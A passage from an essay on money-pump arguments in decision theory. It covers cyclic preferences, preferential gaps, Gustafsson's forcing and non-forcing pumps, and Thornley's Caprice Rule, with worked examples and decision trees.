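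If the preferences contained a forbidden loop, any ordering that kept them would contain it too, which transitivity rules out. For the other direction, we first add X ≿ Z wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Z. This makes the relation transitive, and Szpilrajn's result then extends it to a complete ordering. The first step keeps every strict preference. It could turn X ≻ Y into a tie only by adding Y ≿ X, which requires a chain of weak preferences from Y to X, and that chain together with X ≻ Y would be a forbidden loop.

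An extension of the preferences of the owner of the egg and the album has to keep the egg with a dollar (A+) above the egg alone (A), but it may put the album above both, below both, between them, or level with either one. Now take an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C and a gap between A and C. Its preferences are strongly acyclic, so they too have an extension, but only one, because every transitive ordering that keeps A ≻ B and B ≻ C puts A above C.

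The theorem matters for exploitation because an agent with gaps in its preferences could pick one extension and always choose by it. If there are finitely many options, the extension gives each one a number, so the earlier proof of safety in finite trees without chance events applies. Every extension also keeps A ≻ A−, so the agent never ends with A− when it could have had A. An agent that violates strong acyclicity can't do this, because no ordering agrees with all its preferences. But the preferences of an agent with gaps don't require it to follow one extension throughout.

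Bossert and Suzumura go further and claim that strong acyclicity, which they call consistency, is "exactly what is needed" to avoid a money pump. They argue that an agent whose preferences contain a loop this condition forbids will accept each exchange that leaves it at least as well off, then pay for the one it strictly prefers, and so buy back what it started with. Their example, a house buyer from a 1968 book by Howard Raiffa, has a strict cycle, so it doesn't show why loops that are only partly strict are also dangerous. Their general argument covers those loops, but they assume the agent considers each offer in isolation and accepts every exchange it is indifferent about.

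Gustafsson briefly rebutted an earlier statement of the claim, made by Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura in *Consistent Rationalizability* (2005). He points to pumps against agents that are strongly acyclic but violate completeness or independence. The disagreement over completeness is about what an agent will trade. Bossert and Suzumura count an agent as willing to exchange X for Y only if it ranks Y at least as high as X. Under that definition, it never trades between options it doesn't rank, so a trader can't exploit gaps in its ranking. Gustafsson lets it choose either option when it has no preference between them, and a trader can then try to lead it from A to B and on to A−. So strong acyclicity blocks every pump built from exchanges the agent positively regards as no worse, but not necessarily every pump.

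### Breaking the ties with small charges

In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences pays at the first offer because of what it would do later. This pump fails against both patterns with ties because its last offer is C in exchange for A, and an agent indifferent between them may refuse. The coffee drinker can turn down every offer before that one and end up with three lumps or two, both at least as good as the one-lump cup offered earlier.

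Gustafsson repairs the argument by turning ties into strict preferences, which he calls the souring approach. It needs one new rule: if X ∼ Y and Y− is a slightly worse version of Y, then X ≻ Y−. An agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A prefers A to B by some margin, so there is a slightly worse version of A, A−, with A ≻ A− ≻ B. Since C ∼ A, the rule gives C ≻ A−. The agent then has the strict cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B, and the Upfront Money Pump applies to it.

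The coffee drinker has two ties, so the method takes two charges. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, and let us say would still prefer three if they cost ten cents. Two lumps for free tie with three lumps for free, so by the rule they beat three lumps at ten cents. They beat them by some margin, so two lumps at, say, five cents still do. But one lump for free ties with two lumps for free, and therefore beats two lumps at five cents. The result is a strict cycle:

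1 lump ≻ 2 lumps at 5¢ ≻ 3 lumps at 10¢ ≻ 1 lump

A trader can now make the drinker pay to keep the one-lump cup. For longer loops, Gustafsson finds a tie followed by a strict preference, replaces the tie with a strict preference in the same way, and repeats this until no ties remain.

Gustafsson admits that the new rule is a special case of transitivity, so the argument assumes part of what it is meant to show. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar, while preferring a free trip to Boston to one that costs a dollar. The rule requires this traveller to prefer the free Austin trip to the one-dollar Boston trip, but whether they must is the point at issue. Gustafsson's better reply is that indifference that persists despite a small charge behaves just like a preferential gap, so a version of his money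 pump for completeness applies to it.

That reply is fair, but it changes what the souring approach can prove. If indifference means a tie that any small change breaks, the rule follows from the definition, and the traveller has a gap between Austin and Boston. Whether the traveller is exploitable then depends on whether gaps are dangerous. Without an answer to that question, the souring approach works only on agents whose ties break as easily as the tie between two pots of ten dollar bills.

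### The three-gamble method

Gustafsson's second method leaves the ties alone and compares gambles instead. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and that the agent gives each a probability above zero:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

The method uses a dominance principle, which requires the agent to prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is at least as good in every event and strictly better in some event with positive probability. Suppose the agent's preferences are A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. G₁ beats G₂ in the first event and ties with it in the other two, so G₁ ≻ G₂. G₂ beats G₃ in the third event and ties elsewhere, so G₂ ≻ G₃. G₃ beats G₁ in the second event and ties elsewhere, so G₃ ≻ G₁. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the trader can run the Upfront Money Pump with gambles instead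 of cups of coffee. The same table works for A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, and a larger one works for a loop of any length.

This avoids the charge of assuming transitivity, because the traveller with the trips to Austin and Boston is not a counterexample to the dominance principle. Gustafsson concedes that the principle may instead seem to assume part of the independence axiom, which he later defends using transitivity. He thinks the souring approach is better in this respect.

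Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raises two objections to an earlier version of the method, which Gustafsson published in 2010. The first is that the agent's beliefs determine whether an event has positive probability, and the agent may not trust the trader's roulette wheel. If it thinks the first event can't happen, G₁ loses its only advantage over G₂ and the cycle breaks. So a trader can't be sure of exploiting every such agent. The objection weakens Gustafsson's conclusion about rationality less, because that conclusion requires only one possible situation in which an agent with these preferences is exploited, such as one in which it trusts the wheel.

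The second objection, which Mongin regards as the deeper one, is that the agent's preferences between A, B and C may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) for a year ahead, without knowing how fit they will be. If their fitness is excellent, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if it is mediocre, all three will be equally horrendous. Only if it is fair will they prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, while staying indifferent between Monte Rosa and each of the others. Gambles on the climber's fitness then yield just one strict preference, because the climber is indifferent between all three mountains in the other two events, and a strict cycle requires more than one.

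One reply is to base the gambles on a roulette wheel with red, blue and green areas instead. Mongin objects that this leaves the climber's fitness uncertain. There are now nine combinations of colour and fitness, and each colour covers three in which the climber's preferences differ. However, the trader can apply the dominance principle to the nine combinations themselves. If the colours determine the mountain, as the events do in the table, the climber is indifferent between all the gambles in the six combinations where fitness is excellent or mediocre. In the three where it is fair, the climber prefers each gamble to the next on one colour and is indifferent between them on the other two. This restores the strict cycle, provided the climber gives each of these three combinations a probability above zero.

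Mongin's objection therefore applies only to agents whose preferences between the outcomes change with the result of any chance device the trader could use, like his gambler who is superstitious about colours. Such agents may exist, and he is right that the method doesn't cover every conceivable agent. But it covers far more than the version George Schumm proposed in 1987, which required an agent to have the same intransitive pattern along three separate dimensions of the options.

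### The Strict-Preference Money Pump

The pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A also allows a pump that uses neither method. It breaks the transitivity of strict preference, which requires A ≻ C whenever A ≻ B ≻ C. The coffee drinker's pattern doesn't, because it contains only one strict preference. The agent owns A, and the trader prepares C+, a slightly improved version of C that the agent still ranks below B, so B ≻ C+ ≻ C.

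```
Node 1 --- accept ---> A−
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 2 --- accept ---> B
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 3 --- accept ---> C+
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 4 --- accept ---> C
   |
 refuse
   |
   A
```

At node 4 the agent is indifferent between C and A, so it might take either. If it turns down a certain C+ at node 3, it may therefore end up with C, which is worse, and it doesn't prefer the alternative, A, even to C. Gustafsson's rule of precaution says that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if it might then, without irrationality, take a worse version of that option, unless it prefers the other thing it could get to the worse version. So the agent would take C+ at node 3. It prefers B to C+, so it would take B at node 2, and it prefers A− to B, so it pays at node 1.

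Gustafsson gives a second argument for taking C+ at node 3. It assumes that improving one side of a tie never makes it worse than the other side, so the agent doesn't prefer A to C+. Completeness then gives C+ ≿ A, and C+ is at least as good as anything the agent could get by refusing. This assumption is weaker than the one behind the souring approach, because it allows the tie to remain after the improvement. But neither argument works against the coffee drinker, for whom C ties with B as well as with A. C+ may then be better than both, so the agent no longer has a reason to take B at node 2.

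### A chain that ends in a gap

The remaining pattern is A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A. The agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, although transitivity requires it to prefer A to C.

| Pattern | Condition it breaks | Pump | Extra premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | Acyclicity | Upfront Money Pump | None |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A | Strong acyclicity | Upfront Money Pump, after souring or with three gambles; Strict-Preference Money Pump | A small charge breaks a tie; or the dominance principle; or the rule of precaution |
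| A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A | Strong acyclicity | Upfront Money Pump, after souring or with three gambles | A small charge breaks a tie; or the dominance principle |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A | Transitivity and completeness, but not strong acyclicity | Gustafsson's separate pump for completeness | The premises of that pump, among them the rule of precaution |

Neither of the methods for ties works here. The souring approach requires C ≻ A−, but the gap between C and A may well remain after a small charge on A. The dominance principle requires one gamble's outcome to be at least as good as the other's in every event. For any two gambles in the three-gamble table, one gives A and the other gives C in some event, and neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the principle yields no preference.

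The philosopher Elliott Thornley has stated that Gustafsson's other money pumps assume completeness. According to the premise lists in *Money-Pump Arguments*, this is true of both arguments for full transitivity and of the argument for the transitivity of strict preference. But Thornley is wrong about acyclicity, as the premises of the upfront pump showed, and about strong acyclicity, where Gustafsson himself points out that he doesn't rely on completeness. Gustafsson's lists for transitivity and strong acyclicity differ only in that the first includes completeness and the second uses the version of the upfront pump for cycles of any length. Completeness rules out the patterns that end in a gap, and the pumps against the other patterns would work without it.

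Gustafsson had pointed out this dependence before the book, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). The paper starts with someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and is unwilling to judge either at least as good as the other. On one reading, the person's preferences are incomplete. On another, they are indeterminate, so there is no settled fact about which preference the person has. The paper argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. The proof that completeness completes the cycle suggests why the two readings give different results. If the preferences are indeterminate but complete, then however the matter is settled, an agent with X ≿ Y ≿ Z that lacks X ≿ Z has Z ≻ X. If they are incomplete, there may be nothing to settle. In the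 book, Gustafsson keeps the paper's conditional claim and tries to show that rational preferences can't be incomplete.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion tried to construct a money pump for the fourth pattern. One began with the second pattern, A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. An agent with these preferences starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another for A, and then accepts a dollar to go back to C, leaving the trader a dollar ahead. The post's author replied that this doesn't cover an agent with a gap between A and C. Another participant then proposed letting that agent choose freely between A and C. If it chooses C, as it sometimes should, the trader offers B for a penny and then A for another penny. The agent ends up with A but two pennies poorer, when it could have chosen A at the start.

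The author answered that an agent that knows the offers in advance will see that C leads to A less two pennies, and so will reliably choose A. This doesn't quite follow, because at the second choice the agent can keep C or trade it for A less two pennies, and it presumably has a gap between these too, so it might do either. An agent that follows the rule of precaution does take A at the start. One that doesn't may pick C and then trade it for A less two pennies, but its preferences never require it to take this loss. The author accepted that the scheme seems to work when the agent doesn't know which offers are coming.

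The other participant then changed the example so that choosing A at the start costs a penny. The author's reasoning implies that the agent still chooses A, because A minus one penny is better than A minus two. But when the agent chooses between A and C, both free and with no later offers, it sometimes chooses C. Adding offers after C therefore makes the agent pay a penny to avoid C. The author found this weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but pointed out that the agent doesn't end up in either game with something it likes strictly less than another available option. The other participant thought that paying to avoid extra options was enough like a loss to be a reason for keeping transitivity. Someone else observed that people in negotiations often pay to limit their own options.

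The author is right by the usual definition, because A isn't available for free in the game with the penny, and the agent has no preference between C and what it gets. A trader also can't easily make money from the habit. If an agent that follows the rule of precaution could either pay a penny for A at once, or refuse and then choose between a free A and a C that leads to more offers, it would refuse and take the free A. The comparison with negotiation is less convincing, because negotiators limit their options to influence someone else, while this agent is guarding only against its own later choices.

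The fourth pattern is odd even without a trader. An agent choosing between the egg and the album can take either, and some completed ordering will agree with its choice. An agent with A ≻ B ≻ C that picks C over A acts against every such ordering. The same is true in the representation that Hara and colleagues attribute to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), which covers preferences that satisfy every axiom of expected utility except completeness. In it, the agent has a set of utility functions and ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function. One participant in the discussion had guessed at something similar, an agent that rolls a die to pick a utility function and then follows it. If every function in the set puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C, so no roll leads the agent to pick C over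 A. This is a reason to want transitivity even without completeness, but it doesn't depend on the agent losing anything.

*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) grants that incomplete preferences already leave an agent open to a money pump, but argues that the pump for transitivity is more serious. That fits the premise lists for the first three patterns. However, the paper defines transitivity in terms of strict preference, and an agent with the fourth pattern also violates transitivity in this sense. For that agent, the comparison depends on whether anything can force it to pay.

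The Strict-Preference Money Pump can exploit an agent with a preferential gap if the agent must follow the rule of precaution, even though that rule protects the agent in the LessWrong example. Replace the tie between C and A in that tree with a gap. At node 4, the agent might still take either. At node 3, refusing C+ might therefore leave it with C, and it doesn't prefer A to C, so the rule requires it to take C+. It would then take B at node 2, so it pays for A at node 1. Gustafsson doesn't use the tree this way because he has already assumed completeness by that point.

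## Why a missing preference permits a loss without compelling it

The pump against an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A works only if the agent must follow the rule of precaution. Otherwise the agent can refuse every offer and keep A without going against any of its preferences. The same is true of agents whose preferences are transitive but have a gap, such as the owner of the egg and the album. Their preferences allow them to lose money but don't require it.

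### The single-souring tree

The simplest example is a pump the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The owner of the egg (A) can swap it for the album (B), and then swap the album for the egg less a dollar (A−).

```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> A
   |
 accept
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> B
   |
 accept
   |
   A−
```

The owner knows about both offers in advance and has a gap between A and B, and between A− and B. At node 2, either choice is consistent with their preferences. Backward induction therefore helps them little at node 1, because they can't predict which of the two unranked options they will pick at node 2. If they accept both offers, they end with A− when they could have kept A.

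But they don't have to do this. They can keep the egg at node 1, or take the album and turn down the second offer, and neither result is worse by their own standards than anything else in the tree. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a pump non-forcing if rationality permits the agent to go along with the trader at every step but doesn't require it on at least one step. In a forcing pump, rationality requires it at every step. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing because the candidate with cyclic preferences strictly prefers paying the dean to what they foresee getting otherwise.

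The trader can't count on a profit from the single-souring tree. He starts with the album, but if the owner accepts the first offer and refuses the second, the trader ends up with the egg. If he prefers the album, he is then worse off, which is why Gustafsson finds the tree implausible as a scheme for exploitation. A dealer with no interest in other people's wedding photographs would prefer the egg, but his gain wouldn't be a loss to the owner, who has no preference between the two.

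An owner who settles every gap by tossing a coin does worse in this tree. They keep the egg half the time, end with the album a quarter of the time, and pay the dollar a quarter of the time. Suppose the trader repeats the pair of offers, starting each round from whichever object the owner now holds. Each round has a one in four chance of costing a dollar, so a hundred rounds cost $25 on average, and the owner could have had the object they end with for free. An agent with gaps therefore needs a better way of choosing where it has no preference than tossing a coin at each node.

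A gap permits this loss only if it remains when a small charge is added to one of the options. If the owner were indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the album to A− and refuse the second offer. Gustafsson points out that relabelling the ties of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit.

### A tree with no cautious choice

A cautious owner can avoid any risk in the single-souring tree by keeping the egg at node 1. Gustafsson's Dual-Souring Money Pump removes this safe option by adding a second offer. If the owner refuses the first, the trader offers the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, which would leave the owner with the album less a dollar (B−).

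```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> Node 3 --- refuse ---> A
   |                      |
   |                      +------ accept ---> B−
 accept
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> B
   |
   +------ accept ---> A−
```

This tree also requires a preferential gap between A and B−. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains when a small charge is added to one option, it also remains when some small charge is added to the other instead, since whatever makes the options hard to compare should do so in both directions.

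Accepting at node 1 may lead to A−, which is worse than the A the owner could have kept by refusing twice, and refusing may lead to B−, which is worse than the B available by accepting and then stopping. A cautious owner therefore has no reason to prefer either branch, and one who tosses coins ends with a dominated result half the time instead of a quarter. But the owner can still take the album and stop, or refuse both offers and keep the egg, so this pump is also non-forcing. It is also no better as a source of income for the trader, who may again just swap one object for the other.

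When an agent considers each one-for-one exchange in isolation, it is easy to prove that its preferences can compel a loss only if they contain a cycle. Suppose they compel it to trade A for X₁, X₁ for X₂, and so on until it trades Xₙ for A−. It must then strictly prefer each item to the one before it, so A− ≻ Xₙ ≻ … ≻ X₁ ≻ A. Since A ≻ A−, its preferences form a cycle. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a result of this kind for agents whose preferences are strongly acyclic. Agents with foresight are harder to analyze because what they expect to do later also affects what they do now. Gustafsson uses this fact to build a pump against gaps, and he claims that the pump is forcing.

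### Several utility functions that must agree

An agent with gaps has no single utility function that captures its preferences, but it may have several that capture them together. Suppose the owner of the egg scores everything twice, once for what it would fetch at auction and once for what it means to the family:

| Option | Auction score | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| Egg with a dollar added (A+) | 11 | 5 |
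| Egg (A) | 10 | 4 |
| Egg less a dollar (A−) | 9 | 3 |
| Album (B) | 4 | 10 |

The owner ranks X at least as high as Y only if X scores at least as high as Y in both columns. They then have A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, because being a dollar better off raises the score in both columns. They have a gap between the album and each version of the egg, because one column scores the album higher and the other scores the egg higher, and changing the price by a dollar doesn't reverse either ranking. Wentworth compares this kind of agent to a committee in which every member has a veto.

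For a finite set of options without lotteries, any transitive preferences have such a representation. By Suzumura's theorem they have at least one ordering extension, and if there is a gap between X and Y, some extensions rank X above Y and others rank Y above X. The rankings that all the extensions share are exactly the original preferences. We can write each extension as a column of numbers, and the columns together represent the preferences in place of a single utility function.

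Lotteries require more than an order, because the sizes of the utility numbers matter. Aumann's 1962 paper, which dropped completeness, showed that a single utility function can still respect the preferences an agent has, given suitable versions of the other axioms. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, the function gives X the higher expected utility, but it can also give X the higher expected utility when the agent has no such preference. The sum of the owner's two scores is one such function. It ranks A+ above A and A above A−, but it also ranks A+ above the album by 16 to 14, a ranking the owner doesn't share. An owner who maximised this sum would be safe in the earlier trees, but only by acting on comparisons they don't make.

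Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's 2004 representation adds no comparisons, because it includes only those on which every utility function in a set agrees. Suppose a silver clock scores 6 in both columns. The owner has gaps between the clock and the egg and between the clock and the album, but strictly prefers a coin toss between the egg and the album to the clock, because the toss has an expected score of 7 in both columns. Two agents can therefore have the same gaps between objects but rank lotteries over those objects differently.

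These functions needn't represent separate people or even separate wishes. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that build a ranking from two points of view and treat two options as incomparable if the points of view strongly disagree. In a simplified version of one method, x ranks at least as high as y if it scores at least as well on two out of three criteria, unless y is ahead by 2 or more on some criterion, which acts as a veto.

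Their own example shows how a veto can replace a cycle with gaps. Three options have scores of (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). On a majority of criteria, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. An agent that went by majorities would therefore have cyclic preferences and be open to the Upfront Money Pump. But each winner is 2 points behind on the criterion it loses, so the veto blocks all three comparisons and leaves gaps. The veto doesn't always help, because if we halve all the scores, no lead reaches 2 and the cycle remains.

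### Three rules for choosing across a gap

Under a rule suggested by Wentworth's committee, an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it already has. In the single-souring tree, the owner does not strictly prefer the album to the egg, so they keep the egg. Because every trade gets the agent something it strictly prefers, an agent without cyclic preferences never pays to get back what it started with.

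The rule works less well when the later offer improves on what the owner started with. In the single-sweetening tree, the owner can swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> A
   |
 accept
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> B
   |
 accept
   |
   A+
```

The owner refuses at node 1 and keeps A, even though they strictly prefer A+ and it was available. In the committee, the member who cares about auction prices vetoes the swap for the album because it would lower their score from 10 to 4, even though the two swaps together would raise both members' scores. Foresight doesn't help, because an owner who follows the rule knows that they would also refuse A+ at node 2, where they have no strict preference for it over the album. The owner has therefore followed a dominated plan, although nobody has taken money from them.

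The rule also depends on the agent already having something. If someone offers the agent a free choice between the egg and the album before they own either, the rule doesn't determine which to take.

Thornley proposes a different rule, under which an agent that has turned down an option doesn't later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. Under this rule, the owner may accept the first offer in the single-souring tree. They have then turned down A, so they can't take A− at node 2, and they keep the album. The rule works in the dual-souring tree for the same reason, whichever branch the owner takes.

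Thornley claims that this makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. Taken literally, the rule isn't quite strong enough for that, because it covers only options the agent has already turned down. Suppose the trader first offers to leave if the owner pays him a dollar, and otherwise offers to swap the egg for the album. At the first offer, the owner hasn't turned anything down. If they expect to swap the egg for the album later, they have no preference between that result and A−, so they may pay the dollar. The rule also allows them to keep A at node 1 of the single-sweetening tree. To exclude these results, "turned down" must also include options that the agent gives up in the choice it is making.

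Thornley's Caprice Rule covers these cases. He named it after a rule that Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. Thornley's rule excludes a series of trades if it is dominated, meaning that another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the rest. To apply the rule, the agent therefore has to consider future trades as well as past ones.

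| Rule | Single-souring tree | Single-sweetening tree | Dual-souring tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only for what is strictly preferred (Wentworth) | A | A | A |
| Never take anything strictly worse than an option already turned down (Thornley) | A or B | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Caprice Rule (Thornley) | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

The Caprice Rule doesn't require the owner to prefer either the egg or the album. In the single-sweetening tree, they may still end with B, because B and A+ are unranked, but they never end with plain A.

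The rule does not work if the agent considers only the options still available at each node. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the owner would then be choosing between A− and B. Neither dominates the other, so the rule would allow A−. To avoid this, the owner has to remember that A was available at node 1 or stick to the plan they made there.

An agent with a utility function doesn't need to remember earlier options, because any two options it finds acceptable at node 2 have the same utility. If A is better than one of them, it is better than both. For the owner of the egg, A is better than A− but not better than B, even though A− and B are both acceptable when compared only with each other. This is why a missing preference permits a loss, and why remembering earlier options can prevent it.

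### Why the rule never overrides a preference

Thornley argues that remembering an earlier offer doesn't amount to refusing to act on one's preferences. He proves that his rule never requires the agent to choose against a strict preference, assuming that strict preference is transitive and that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered and can use backward induction.

Suppose that at node 1 the agent can stop with X or go on to node 2, where it chooses between Y and Z. The proof is by contradiction:

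1. The agent goes on to node 2 only if at least one of Y and Z is not strictly worse than X. If both were worse, it would foresee this and stop with X. This step uses foreknowledge of the offers and backward induction.
2. Suppose that at node 2 the rule does require the agent to act against a strict preference. Then it forbids one outcome, say Y, and leaves only Z, although Y ≻ Z.
3. The rule forbids Y only because X ≻ Y. Since Y ≻ Z as well, transitivity of strict preference gives X ≻ Z.
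4. So X is strictly better than both Y and Z, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley notes that the proof generalises easily to trees with more outcomes. The main idea is that if the rule permits an outcome A, it also permits any outcome B that the agent prefers to A. If the agent had turned down something better than B, that option would by transitivity also be better than A, and the rule would forbid both. The agent therefore never has to pass over a better outcome to obey the rule. In a long tree, it must also keep a permitted outcome within reach, which it can do by picking an undominated outcome at the start and heading for it.

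Step 1 works only if the owner knows about the later offers in advance. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, expecting to keep it, and the trader then reveals that the owner must exchange it for either the egg less one dollar or the egg less two. Both are worse than the egg the owner turned down, so the rule forbids both, and the owner can't obey it. The same could happen to an owner who knew about the offers but didn't think ahead. Thornley defends the assumptions that the owner knows the offers and thinks ahead on the grounds that a loss that comes from ignorance or poor reasoning needn't count against the agent's preferences. Gustafsson defends his requirement that the agent know the whole set-up in much the same way.

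The result shows that gaps in preferences differ from cycles. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate with cyclic preferences must override their preference for C at node 3 to stick to a plan of keeping contract A. The owner of the egg only has to choose the album over A−, and their preferences leave that choice open.

This supports the other half of AK's conjecture, that gaps are harmless, but only if the agent's choice is allowed to depend on an option it can no longer reach. Under decision-tree separability, which forbids this, the owner has no reason at node 2 to treat A− differently from B, so Gustafsson can accept every step of Thornley's proof and still reject the rule.

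### Dropping transitivity as well

Step 3 fails for an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A. The candidate in the dean's office could easily have these preferences. They might prefer the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), and the associate one to the assistant one (C), but have no preference between A and C, which differ more in both rank and salary.

Suppose the candidate holds contract C. The dean offers to exchange it for A and, if they refuse, offers to exchange it for B.

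```
Node 1 --- accept ---> A
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 2 --- accept ---> B
   |
 refuse
   |
   C
```

The candidate may refuse A at node 1, since they have no preference between A and C. At node 2 they strictly prefer B to C, but Thornley's rule forbids choosing B because it is worse than A, which they have turned down. They have to keep C, which is worse than a contract they could have had. Transitivity would have prevented this, because the candidate would also have preferred A to C. Both results at node 2 would then have been worse than A, so they would have accepted A at node 1.

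The candidate's choice at node 1 depends on how they expect to choose at node 2. If they expect to act on their preference there, refusing A leads to B, which is worse, so they accept A and the rule never applies. They may refuse A only if they expect to follow the rule, because refusing then leads to C. If we read "turned down" in the wider sense, taking C at node 2 means turning down B, so the rule forbids C as well as B. The candidate then can't obey the rule at node 2 and has to accept A at node 1.

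Under Wentworth's rule, the candidate refuses A because they don't strictly prefer it to C, and then accepts B because they do. They end with B although A was available, so this plan is also dominated.

No set of utility functions represents these preferences, so we have to reword the Caprice Rule before applying it. We can state it in terms of strict preference, to exclude any plan whose result is strictly worse than another available result. The rule then excludes C because B is better, and B because A is better, so the candidate accepts A at once. They never reach node 2, so they never have to act against a preference. This is still odd in the same way as the LessWrong example, because the later offer of B settles a choice between A and C that would otherwise be open.

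Some philosophers consider this way of choosing acceptable. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require preferences to be complete, and therefore doesn't require them to be transitive. On his view, strong acyclicity is enough. He proposes a rule called Strong Maximality, which removes every option that is strictly worse than another, and then removes any remaining option that ties with one already removed. Bradley shows that this rule always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are strongly acyclic. Of the candidate's three contracts, the rule leaves only A.

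Strong Maximality doesn't prevent the loss in the single-souring tree, because it permits both A− and B at node 2. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adds a memory to the rule. When the rule permits several plans, the agent avoids those that were strictly worse than another plan at an earlier node. The owner of the egg then keeps the album at node 2. The paper proves that in finite trees without chance events, an agent with strongly acyclic preferences that follows the amended rule never ends up with a dominated plan. This holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every node, and for one that uses backward induction and considers each way it might settle a later gap. The second agent can end up with a dominated plan if it follows Strong Maximality without the memory.

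The paper also extends the result to trees with chance events. For the agent that replans at every node, this extension also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this condition.

The agent uses the memory only to choose between plans that Strong Maximality has already accepted, so the memory can't make it act against a strict preference, even if its preferences aren't transitive. If the candidate refused A by mistake, they would take B at node 2 under Strong Maximality, which would permit nothing else there, but they would keep C under Thornley's rule.

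## The argument that incomplete preferences do compel a loss

The owner of the egg and the album can avoid losing money by letting an option they turned down earlier affect a later choice. Under decision-tree separability, only the options still available affect what it is rational to choose, so rationality can't require the owner to do this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson combines separability with a rule of caution to build a pump that he claims is forcing. He argues that a rational agent with a preferential gap must pay at the first offer. If he is right, AK was wrong to think gaps are harmless.

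### The Precaution Money Pump

The owner holds the egg (A) and knows in advance that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the owner accepts one. He first offers to go away for a dollar, leaving the owner with the egg less a dollar (A−). If they refuse, he asks for two dollars (A−−). If they refuse again, he offers the album (B) in exchange for the egg. His last offer is the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar (B−). An owner who refuses all four keeps the egg and all their money.

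```
Node 1 --- accept ---> A−
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 2 --- accept ---> A−−
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 3 --- accept ---> B
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 4 --- accept ---> B−
   |
 refuse
   |
   A
```

The pump works only because the owner might accept the offers at nodes 2 and 4, even though each is a worse version of the offer just before it. For this to be possible, the gap between the egg and the album must remain both when the egg carries a two-dollar charge (A−− ∥ B) and when the album carries a one-dollar charge (A ∥ B−).

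At node 4 the owner has no preference between A and B−, so they might rationally choose either. At node 3, accepting gives them the album for certain, while refusing might leave them with B−, which is worse than the album, or with the egg, which they don't prefer to the album. A cautious owner therefore takes the album. This makes node 2 a choice between A−− and the album, and again they might choose either. At node 1, refusing might therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to the album, which they don't prefer to A−. So the cautious owner pays the dollar, although they could have kept it by refusing every offer.

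Gustafsson calls this way of reasoning precautionary backward induction. An outcome of an option is "allowed" if the agent could reach it by choosing that option and then making no irrational choices. Under this principle, it is irrational to choose X over Y if some allowed outcome of X is worse than some allowed outcome of Y, and no allowed outcome of Y is worse than any allowed outcome of X. In this tree, the principle gives the same results as the narrower rule of precaution from the Strict-Preference Money Pump.

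This scheme suits the trader much better than the single-souring and dual-souring trees, because he gets a dollar and keeps his album. He can also make the extra charge at node 2 tiny. If he asks for $1 and then for $1.01, the owner pays a dollar to avoid possibly paying a cent more. Gustafsson adds that if small differences in price don't change the owner's preferences, the trader can begin by demanding a large sum and, if the owner refuses, run the pump repeatedly for gradually smaller payments. The cautious owner then pays the large sum at the first offer.

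### Trusting oneself at later nodes

In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Here, refusing at node 2 is not irrational and leads to node 3, so Gustafsson needs a new proof that the owner must pay. As before, he assumes only that the owner stays rational and trusts their own rationality at nodes they can reach without an irrational choice.

1. Suppose the owner can reach node 4 without an irrational choice. They might then take either A or B− there. They know this at node 3, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse the album. This contradicts the supposition.
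2. Suppose they can reach node 3 without an irrational choice. By step 1, refusing there is irrational, so they would take the album. At node 2 they might therefore end up with A−− or with the album, and precaution makes it irrational to refuse at node 1. This is another contradiction.
3. Suppose they can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. By step 2, refusing there is irrational, so they would take A−−. But they prefer A−, so it was irrational to refuse at node 1.

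According to step 3, if refusing at node 1 were rational, the owner would be bound to take A−− over the album. That looks odd because the owner has no preference between the two, but Gustafsson concludes that refusing at node 1 isn't rational.

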